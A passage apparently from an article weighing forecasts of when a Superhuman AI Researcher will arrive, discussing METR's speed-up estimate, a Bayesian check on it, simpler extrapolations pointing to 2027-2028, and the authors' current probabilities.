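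This follows from a stated model, but it has two weaknesses. First, it takes METR's estimate as given, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3, which would make AI's share about 1.2. Suppose someone trusted the old model's 4% probability that a figure this high was true, and thought METR would report such a figure half the time if it was true and 5% of the time if it was not. After the report, she would think it only 29% likely to be true. Second, the filter keeps the structure of a model that has just failed badly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

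They therefore compared the result with simpler extrapolations. Most gave dates in the second half of 2027, and one gave mid-2028. One extrapolation assumed no further acceleration and still predicted a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. This makes the conclusion less dependent on the filtered model. But several of the extrapolations use Anthropic's own reports or METR's study of Anthropic, so a mistake about that company could affect many of them at once.

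In August, Kokotajlo gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the authors now expect one in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These are now short-term forecasts that can be checked within about 13 months. They assume no large deliberate slowdown in AI development, so a long pause could leave them untested.
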